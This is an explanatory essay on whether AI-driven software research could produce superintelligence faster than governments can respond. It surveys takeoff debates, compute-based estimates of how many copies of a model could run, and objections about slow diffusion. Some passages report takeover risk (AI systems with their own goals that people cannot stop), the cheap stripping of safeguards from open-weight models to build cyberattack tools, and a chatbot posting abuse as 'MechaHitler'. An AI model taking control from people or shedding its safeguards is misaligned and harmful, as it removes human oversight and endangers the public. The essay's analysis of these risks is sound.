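# Could superintelligence arrive suddenly from software research, and could governments respond in time?

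## The argument and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet. Researchers call the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence the takeoff, and they have argued about its length for decades. A fast takeoff would last months or less, and a slow one would last many years. The length matters to governments because laws, treaties and inspection regimes take time to set up, and a fast takeoff could be over before any of them was in force.

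Much of the present worry is about software. In AI, the word covers algorithms, data, training methods, tools and anything else that improves a system apart from more or better chips. Improving an algorithm doesn't require building a factory. If AI systems took over the job of improving AI software, each gain could bring the next one sooner, even if the world's stock of chips stayed the same. This is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

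### Four premises

The argument that it could outrun governments has four premises:

1. Working out how to build superintelligence is the slowest step. Rolling it out takes less time.
2. AI can do that research, a growing share of it now and eventually all of it.
3. A finished system is software, so its owner can copy it at once onto chips that already exist.
4. Governments need longer to respond than the time that remains.

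If all four premises are true, governments may miss the response window, the time between the first credible sign of a takeoff and the point after which a given measure no longer works. Critics reject different premises, and the futures they expect instead are quite different.

If research is not the slowest step toward superintelligence, speeding it up hardly changes when superintelligence arrives. Building chip factories or power stations might take longer, and so might collecting data. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) finds it plausible, though not certain, that AI could become superhuman at AI research and still lack the information it needs to master other fields, which someone would have to collect. If one of these steps is the slowest, governments would probably see a long build-up first.

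Human researchers might also stay indispensable, in which case superintelligence, if it arrived at all, would come only as fast as they could work. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, supports this view with an experiment from the summer of 2026. AI agents worked on the research questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses and at dropping an approach that had plainly failed. By contrast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. They mean roughly that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human team in the world.

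More data may not settle this disagreement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers from AI companies, government and universities. Participants could not agree whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off. The two camps also started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so each could reconcile the same new evidence with its own view.

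*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that a company can start millions of instances of an AI far more cheaply than it can train millions of employees. The copying premise rests on this difference, and would fail if the first superintelligence needed so much computing power that its owner could run only a few copies. Governments would then gain the time it took to add chips or make the system cheaper to run.

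Finally, the argument assumes that governments would respond too slowly. If they were quick enough, the conclusion would be false even if every other premise were true. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that challenges will arrive much faster than human institutions can normally handle them, leaving no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. But officials can make this premise false more directly than any other, by having measures ready.

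### What makes a step the slowest

Engineers call the stage that sets a project's finishing date the "long pole". For example, if a company starts all three stages of launching a new kind of AI service on the same day, and the launch happens when all three are complete, the long pole is the stage that takes longest.

| Stage | Time it takes | Launch date if this stage alone takes half as long |
|---|---|---|
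| Working out the method | 24 months | Month 14 |
| Building the data centre | 14 months | Month 24 |
| Preparing sales and support | 6 months | Month 24 |

Under the original plan, the launch comes in month 24. Only faster research can bring that date forward, so finishing the data centre in seven months or having a brilliant sales team would make no difference to it.

Faster research helps only up to a point, though. If the research takes 12 months instead of 24, the launch moves to month 14, because the data centre is then the slowest step. Even if the research took a single afternoon, the launch would still be in month 14. An AI that made research a hundred times quicker would therefore not make the whole project a hundred times quicker unless the other stages were short or already complete. The copying premise matters here because, if the data centre is already standing when the research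 starts, its 14 months drop out of the schedule.

The table leaves out how the stages depend on one another in real projects. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and they learn from customers.

### Three senses of deployment

"Roll-out" and "deployment" cause a lot of confusion here, because people use them for at least three different things.

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own AI system, often before or without public release. This is routine, and Toner and colleagues found that researchers at leading AI companies often start working with new models before the public gets them. One company employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to produce around a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

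Public release gives customers access through an app or a paid interface for programmers. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through firms, institutions and daily life. It mostly happens after public release and can take much longer.

Physical deployment means machines: robots, laboratories, power plants, and the factories that make chips and more robots.

A software intelligence explosion could begin with AI deployed only inside the company developing it. Even if hospitals and law firms take ten years to adopt AI, that delay alone would not stop a company from using its newest model to build the next one. Toner and colleagues warn that an enormous acceleration could take place in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside them.

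Expectations differ most about physical deployment. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

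On the fast view Cotra describes, physical technology barely changes while the software loop runs for some months. Then a vastly superhuman AI produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the loop cannot really get going until machines have also automated the physical side of making AI, so signs of it show up in the physical world earlier. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks expect no takeoff at all, and think AI that automates science would speed research up modestly or merely keep it from stagnating.

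### From Good's explosion to Bostrom's formula

The idea of a feedback loop is older than almost all of the technology. In 1965, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

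This reasoning has a gap. A machine that can improve itself might need a year for the first improvement, three years for the next and ten for the one after that. It would keep getting better without any explosion. An explosion depends on whether the machine's ability grows faster than the difficulty of the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, took up this question in 2013 in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which starts from Good's paragraph and asks how much extra thinking power a mind gains by using its thinking to improve itself.

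The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same issue into a formula in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

$$\text{rate of improvement in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system smarter, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. It is low when a little effort produces a large gain and high when the easy gains are gone. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement, unless recalcitrance also doubles, in which case the rate stays the same.

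Bostrom paid particular attention to what he called the crossover, the point after which most of the effort to improve the system comes from the system itself. After that point, each improvement increases the effort going into the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth compounds, but if it rises as fast as the effort does, improvement continues at a steady rate. Later mathematical work on the feedback loop is largely an attempt to find out which case is closer to the truth. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might even fall, for instance if only one missing insight were holding a project back.

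Nobody has a unit for measuring this kind of intelligence, so the formula can help show where people disagree, but it can't predict a date. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, which defends the book against one of its critics, notes that Bostrom offered the equations "for illustration only". In one worked example, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, but Bostrom immediately adds that the assumption of constant recalcitrance would fail before then, as the system neared the physical limits of computing.

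The book also sorted takeoffs by length. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, a slow takeoff in this scheme lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Usage has since shifted, and many people now call a takeoff of a few years slow.

### Sudden or gradual

That shift is partly due to a long-running argument between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. The two debated in an online chat in September 2021, and *MIRI Conversations* summarises their positions. Christiano defended a "soft" takeoff, in which investment and ability increase continuously and the world already looks very strange by the time AI reaches human level. Yudkowsky defended a "hard" takeoff, in which human-level AI arrives as an abrupt phase change.

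Christiano had earlier proposed a test to distinguish slow takeoffs from fast ones. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At roughly the recent growth rate of 3 percent a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

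The reasoning is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already has large effects. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the disagreement is mainly about the period before the incredibly powerful AI exists.

Yudkowsky accepts that there will be predecessors and denies that they need matter much. Chimpanzee brains are very like human brains, yet chimpanzees do not have a tenth of the human effect on the planet. A small change in design can carry a mind over a threshold. Christiano's answer is that evolution was not selecting apes for their usefulness, whereas engineers do select AI for usefulness and will squeeze what they can out of every intermediate version. Yudkowsky also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep the weaker systems from showing up much in economic statistics, so output could stay on trend until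 very near the end. (Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, has a scenario in which the jump comes from a new kind of AI altogether.)

A "gradual" takeoff is a smooth one, however many years it takes, but readers can easily take the word to mean "there is plenty of time". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a short, exasperated post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the vocabulary for this reason.

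A made-up example shows how much the two can differ. An economy produces 100 units a year, of which AI accounts for 1. If the AI part triples every year while the other 99 units stay constant, total output grows by 2 percent in the first year, 6 percent in the second, 17 in the third, 43 in the fourth and 90 in the fifth. AI grows at the same rate throughout, but a finance ministry that watches only the total would see little unusual for two years, and three years later the economy would be more than three times its original size. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, also on LessWrong, makes the general point that AI can progress gradually as a technology and still affect economic output suddenly. The example even counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because output does not double within a single year until year six.

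Christiano's own timelines have since become very short. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in November 2026, shortly after joining OpenAI's board, he opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He uses "takeover", as distinct from "takeoff", to mean a situation in which AI systems with goals of their own run things, and an ordinary person or a president who wanted to stop them would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He puts the chance of this happening within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible.

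In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence in the coming year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10 percent than 1 percent. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop working on better algorithms "right now".

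These are personal judgements, and other well-informed people disagree. Later that month, Patel (2026) hosted a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the 2027 prediction, put the chance above 50 percent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility but worries that some people now treat it as the expected case.

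World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so if superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and output then doubled within twelve months, Christiano's own test would class the takeoff as fast. Whether the takeoff is fast or slow, its effects might not appear in economic data in time for governments to respond. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until an AI system has some ability, the time until it changes the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. The third could come before the second. Christiano told Patel that he doubts present arrangements for assessing risk and governing AI are mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong, or to respond properly.

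## Why research, and not roll-out, may be the slowest step

A finished AI model is a file of weights, the numbers set during training, and any sufficiently powerful set of chips can load the file and run the model. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has a trillion weights. They take up about 500 gigabytes, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power and money going into AI. At 100 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a large data centre, the file could reach another set of chips in 40 seconds.

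Producing the file the first time takes years of research to find methods that work, and then a training run that occupies many thousands of chips for months. Nobody has to repeat this work to make further copies, which need only chips and electricity to run.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that a company could teach one automated researcher how its projects work and then make copies that already know (*II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*).

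If the chips are already running, roll-out in this narrow sense takes minutes or hours, and research is by far the slower step. How much the copies could achieve depends partly on how many the chips can run.

### Counting the copies

The chips that trained a model are free once training ends, so they give a rough idea of how many copies its owner could run straight away. The numbers here are illustrative and don't describe a particular model. Suppose a training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations (single multiplications or additions) and lasts 100 days. The chips must then perform

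$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{100\times 86{,}400\ \text{seconds}} \approx 5.8\times10^{19}\ \text{operations per second}$$

Models write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word. Each weight the model uses costs about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Many models use only some of their weights for any given token, and engineers call those the active parameters. A model with 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs

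$$2\times(2\times10^{11})\times 50 = 2\times10^{13}\ \text{operations per second}$$

Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 2.9 million copies. Chips usually run models much less efficiently than they train them, and at a tenth of the efficiency there would be about 290,000 copies.

Most of these inputs look reasonable. The largest training run in Epoch AI's data as of mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and many leading models needed less. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post by backslashN (2026), quotes Anthropic as saying that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10²⁶ operations, though a reply points out that the largest may have used more. The assumed speed of 50 tokens a second is within the range of 30 to 60 that Epoch AI found when it spot-checked commercial services. The number of active parameters is a guess, because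 the big American companies keep theirs secret. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion per token, and Epoch suspects that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger.

Efficiency is harder to estimate because it depends on how much text each copy (here, one conversation) has to keep in memory. To write a token, the chips read the model's weights from memory, and hundreds of conversations can share that one reading. But the chips must also read a separate stored record of each conversation's text so far. For Kimi K2.6, that record takes up about 0.3 gigabytes for a request of 8,000 tokens and, at the same rate, more than 4 gigabytes for one of 128,000. Epoch estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips could together write 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi if all the requests were short, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, if all were long, as research agents' jobs tend to be.

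The training run may also be a poor guide to how many chips a company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the speed per chip listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, that many H100s could in theory perform 3.4 × 10²¹ operations a second, nearly 60 times the figure for the training run.

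| Assumption | Copies at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|
| Training chips, as efficient as in training | 2.9 million |
| Training chips, a tenth as efficient | 290,000 |
| The same, with a further 40-fold loss for long jobs | About 7,000 |
| OpenAI's whole stock at the end of 2025, at a tenth of its paper speed | About 17 million |

A copy may do much more or much less work than a person, though. Aschenbrenner guesses that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a copy that writes 50 a second produces 30 times as many. If its tokens were as useful as a person's, 290,000 copies would do the work of 8.7 million people. But *Counting AGIs*, a long essay on LessWrong, estimates that a model might need anywhere from 1 to 10,000 times as many tokens as a person for the same job. At 1,000 times as many, the copies would do the work of 8,700 people. That would still be a lot of AI researchers,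 since the essay estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of people are behind current progress. The 40-fold loss for long jobs would reduce the workforce to about 220, no more than a medium-sized research group.

The estimate depends most on how many tokens a model needs per job, and nobody knows what that number will be for a system that can do all of an AI researcher's work, so published estimates differ widely. Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated that the computing power behind GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, while Aschenbrenner expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives Epoch's upper bound as nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist, provided they run on cheap models.

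Developers may be able to run more copies of their models even as the models get larger. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much data, training takes 100 times as many operations, but writing a token takes only ten times as many. To finish training in the same time, the developer needs 100 times as much computing power, which could then run ten times as many copies. Long reasoning before each answer works against this gain, because each job then takes more tokens.

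### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of one model as agents on a single mathematics problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the agents' proof that speeds can grow this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to turn it into a form that a computer could check.

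OpenAI had been training the model only since August 28 when it launched the agents on September 1, after hearing a rumour that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Training continued while the agents worked, and OpenAI switched them to a better version when one became available, which a research institute cannot do with its human staff.

The agents generated about 130 billion tokens on the problem. If all 10,000 worked throughout, each generated about 41 tokens a second, close to the illustrative 50, for a total of about 410,000 a second. Epoch AI estimates that one rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips could generate tokens almost that fast with Kimi K2.6 if the requests were short. OpenAI's model is probably much larger and its agents had long jobs, so the company must have used many more racks. Those racks still probably held only a small part of OpenAI's chips.

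OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, or $650 per agent.

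Mathematics suits this approach especially well because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's staff also guided the agents. They divided them into groups, gave the groups different versions of the problem, and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between them. They concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem in about 50 hours. Even so, the company went from a rumour to a checked proof within a week, and making more copies of the model was one of the easier parts.

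### Internal use and downloadable weights

A company can use an AI model internally without releasing it to customers, as OpenAI did with the model that found the proof. A company that wants 10,000 more automated researchers therefore needs only enough chips to run them. Chips would not be enough if, as some critics argue, AI can only keep improving through use in the outside world.

AI companies also need their chips to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. It also found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply them grew 3.4-fold, and Anthropic had already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. A company that moves chips from customers to its own agents therefore gives up revenue, but it can do so quickly, and outsiders might notice only slower service.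 It may not need to move many chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, expected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 percent of its computing power.

As long as the weights stay inside the company, its managers, or a government with authority over them, can order the copies shut down. They lose that option if the company makes the model "open-weight" by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

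In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They examined companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Models are harder for inspectors to find than a radio on a mast, because anyone can download a model once, change it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

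Users can also remove a model's safeguards. The committees say this takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing for a recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu. They cite an American developer's finding that the Zhipu model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's maker had considered it too dangerous for general release.

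*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models once they are in wide use would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen are making a case against Chinese technology, but their point about recall would apply equally to an American open-weight model or to stolen weights. A business can replace a model in its own products with some months of work. But even after a removal effort lasting years, copies would survive on private machines, and one is enough to make more. There are many copies to find, since models based on Alibaba's Qwen were already the largest family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in March 2026, according to *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China.

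Once a model is published, it is too late for any measure that depends on controlling who has it. A government could still try to limit the chips people run it on.

### Chips, power, robots and laboratories

Copying is quick only up to the number of copies that existing chips can run. Running more requires building more chips and data centres, which is slow compared with transferring a file. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's data draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. Construction is still very fast by normal industrial standards. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months.

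The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's total AI compute because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that this could end within a few years, after which their computing power could grow only about as fast as chip production allows. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, so speeding up chip production much further would take dramatic economic changes. Electricity may also limit growth. *Counting AGIs* extended an Epoch projection and found that power would limit the largest training runs from 2030.

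Robots and laboratories matter less at first, because AI researchers work on computers, but they matter a great deal for nearly everything else that people hope or fear a superintelligence would do. A million copies of an AI chemist would still need laboratories, and their experiments would still take as long as the chemicals need to react. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out that robotics has been a relatively slow area of AI, and that experiments on chip hardware have to happen in the physical world, which makes it harder for an AI to get quick feedback.

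### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought use these differences to divide the old idea of an intelligence explosion into three feedback loops. AI could improve AI software, design better chips, or (with robots) build more chips.

| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new leading model | About 50% |
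| Chip technology | Research at companies that design chips or make the machines for them | Months to adapt factories, and many months to print the chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

"Accelerates" means that each equal step in AI's abilities takes less time than the one before. The percentages are rough judgements by Davidson and colleagues, who assume that AI has fully taken over the work in question and that neither regulation nor conflict interferes. The real chances are therefore lower.

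The software loop has the shortest delay because each round ends with a new file that existing chips can run immediately. Some rounds don't need a full training run, because developers can improve a model after its main training, for instance by training it further on new examples or giving it better tools. They can test some of these changes within a day.

A better chip design takes longer to have an effect. Factories can start printing some new designs within weeks, but a few new chips add little to the millions already in use. Davidson and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's sales growth that printing as many AI chips as already exist would take about 12 months. Building more factories would take years.

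Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to take over software research first. AI companies can record their own staff at work and train models on the results, but much of the knowledge needed to make chips is held by specialists at other companies, who pass it on from master to apprentice.

If the software loop is strong enough by itself, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and colleagues call it an AI-technology explosion if it also needs better chips, and a full-stack explosion if it needs more chip factories as well. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent with the software and chip-technology loops combined, and about 90 percent with all three.

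So the route that would leave governments the least time is also the least certain to work. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion makes AI's use of computing power about 1,000 times more effective and then slows down, after which further progress depends on more chips and factories. In another, software and chip design are too weak to accelerate progress on their own, so it speeds up only gradually as industry expands. They think a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days is very unlikely, because training takes months and computing power is limited.

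The route also affects which governments have any influence. Most AI chips and leading developers are in the United States, so a software explosion would most likely happen there, possibly inside one company. An AI-technology explosion would also depend on places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies are vital to the chip industry. A full-stack explosion would need mines, builders and power stations in many countries, perhaps including China and the Gulf states. More governments would then control something the project needed, and they would have longer to decide how to respond.

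### Waymo's slower expansion

Waymo's driverless taxis combine software with hardware. The company began as a Google project in 2009, opened fully driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, and opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. It can send improved driving software to its whole fleet over the air, but to add a taxi it has to buy a car, fit it with sensors and find somewhere to charge, clean and repair it. A new city may require permits and months of testing on local streets.

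Waymo spent some of those four years between Phoenix and San Francisco on research rather than roll-out, because its engineers had to make the software handle harder streets. But even with perfect software in 2020, the company would still have needed a car for each simultaneous ride and permission to put those cars on the road. An AI company that finished an automated researcher could run thousands of copies the same day, on chips it already uses.

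## The objection that AI spreads slowly and must learn from use

Self-driving cars also appear in the best-known argument that AI will change society slowly, the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They think AI could matter as much as electricity or the internet, which they also count as "normal" technologies, but they don't expect a better model to change the world quickly.

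In a newer objection, *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI cannot become superintelligent until people have put it to work across the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow diffusion delays the effects of capable AI, whereas Reed thinks it delays the capability itself.

### Invention, application and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications with them, and spreading those applications through society. Invention can move fast. Building a product for hospital wards takes longer, because the developers have to find out how it fails there. Diffusion is slower still. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that its speed depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations work out new business models.

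Their historical model is the electrification of factories. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought little benefit by itself. The large gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and learned by trial and error how to run them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about AI comes mainly from decisions with serious consequences for individuals. They and their colleagues earlier collected about 50 cases in which organisations use machine learning to predict what a person will do or what will happen to them, and then act on the prediction. For example, courts estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and agencies estimate whether a child is at risk of mistreatment. Most of these systems apply regression, a statistical technique far older than modern AI, to a few hand-picked facts about each person. None uses a transformer, the type of neural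 network behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that use in these fields is decades behind invention. They think safety is a major reason, because a complicated model is hard to test for every situation in which it will be used.

They give the example of a tool from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this encourage caution, and so do regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. But the Epic case can also support the opposite conclusion, because hospitals were using the tool before anyone knew how badly it worked.

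Narayanan and Kapoor also think the outside world limits how quickly AI can learn. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, which improved the software again. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how much the developers could expand each round of testing. They predict similar limits wherever learning requires experiments on people, as in medicine or economic policy.

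Narayanan and Kapoor are more tentative about AI research itself, where they expect AI to do a gradually growing share of the work. Researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and neglected neural networks for decades, so many more papers may not mean faster progress. Narayanan and Kapoor add that their main argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think both benefits and risks arise mostly when people deploy AI.

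### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that they look only at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace of diffusion. A hospital has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff before it can use a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption by legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Neither figure measures how much of the work changed, and the group concedes that there was still no good AI tool for predicting sepsis.

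Companies can be reckless too. In 2025 the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it for facts after it returned.

The group adds that its scenario depends mainly on three early adopters: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are good at using AI. In one survey, 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. The group accepts that industry faces more barriers, especially where it needs robots or refitted factories.

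AI Futures responds to the argument about speed limits by pointing out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It suspects that machines took decades because they learn much less from each example. If a future AI learned at least as much from each example as a person does, the supposed limit would be higher. The group therefore treats data efficiency, the amount a system learns from a given quantity of data, as a number to estimate and include in a forecast. It applies the same reasoning to social knowledge, and notes that ChatGPT alone has a few hundred million conversations a day to learn from.

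The comparison with a teenager is imperfect, because a new driver has already spent about sixteen years learning to see, move about and guess what other people will do. Even so, a self-driving company's cars can together collect far more than sixteen years of driving.

AI Futures says self-improvement is the key disagreement and complains that the essay treats it as a side issue. Both sides agree that a single discontinuous jump is unlikely, but AI Futures expects progress to become extremely fast while remaining smooth.

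### Wide use and small economic effects

A technology can reach many people and still do little for the economy. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 which found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but that it was used for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The study estimated a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to making each of those hours a quarter more productive.

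Use has grown quickly since then, though the numbers depend on what each survey counts. The table combines polls of American adults from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) with a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees covered in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

| Poll (2026) | People | Use of AI | Share |
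|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | US adults | Any use of chatbots | 49% |
| Pew Research Center, February | US adults | Chatbots daily | 24% |
| SSRS, published in February | US adults | A chatbot weekly | 52% |
| SSRS, May | US adults | AI weekly | 65% |
| Gallup, February | US employees | Any use at work | 50% |
| Gallup, February | US employees | Daily use at work | 13% |

Pew's figure for people who use chatbots at all was lower than SSRS's figure for people who use one every week, so small differences between polls mean very little. A rise of 13 points in three months within one company's polling is harder to dismiss. Gallup's figure for any use of AI at work was 21 percent in mid-2023.

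Half of US employees now use AI at work, but that figure covers anyone who used it in some form over the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026). In the same poll, 65 percent felt positive about AI's effect on productivity. Tech Newsday also mentions a National Bureau of Economic Research survey in which more than 80 percent of companies using AI had yet to see productivity gains that they could tie directly to lower costs or staffing. Both results could be true, because employees may save an hour and spend it on something else, or leave a colleague to check the output.

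AI Futures was right that individuals would take up chatbots without waiting for institutions, but the evidence on economic effects up to early 2026 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. These surveys came before the strongest models of the autumn, and the figure about firms is a second-hand report of one survey, so I would not give it much weight.

Surveys of ordinary workers also have little to do with a software intelligence explosion, which depends on a few thousand people at AI companies. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* includes an estimate from October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That growth can't last long, since a year of it would multiply use by about 4,000. Heavier use also doesn't guarantee faster research, but adoption this fast is very far from a delay of decades.

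### Reed's argument that AI needs practice

Reed accepts that AI might take over AI research completely, but doubts that a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers, largely cut off from the economy, would learn to cure Alzheimer's disease, design tiny killer drones or run a large company.

Reed thinks today's models become good at whatever they get to practise, which would explain why their abilities are so uneven. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models, says an engineer spends a week on each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. If skill in coding and research brought every other skill with it, developers would not need to fix failures one at a time.

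Most jobs also lack the data a model would need for practice. Programming is unusual because the text of a program is the work itself, and the internet is full of programs. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice, but no record of the steps someone took to do it. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Better data efficiency, which lets a model learn more from each example, doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist.

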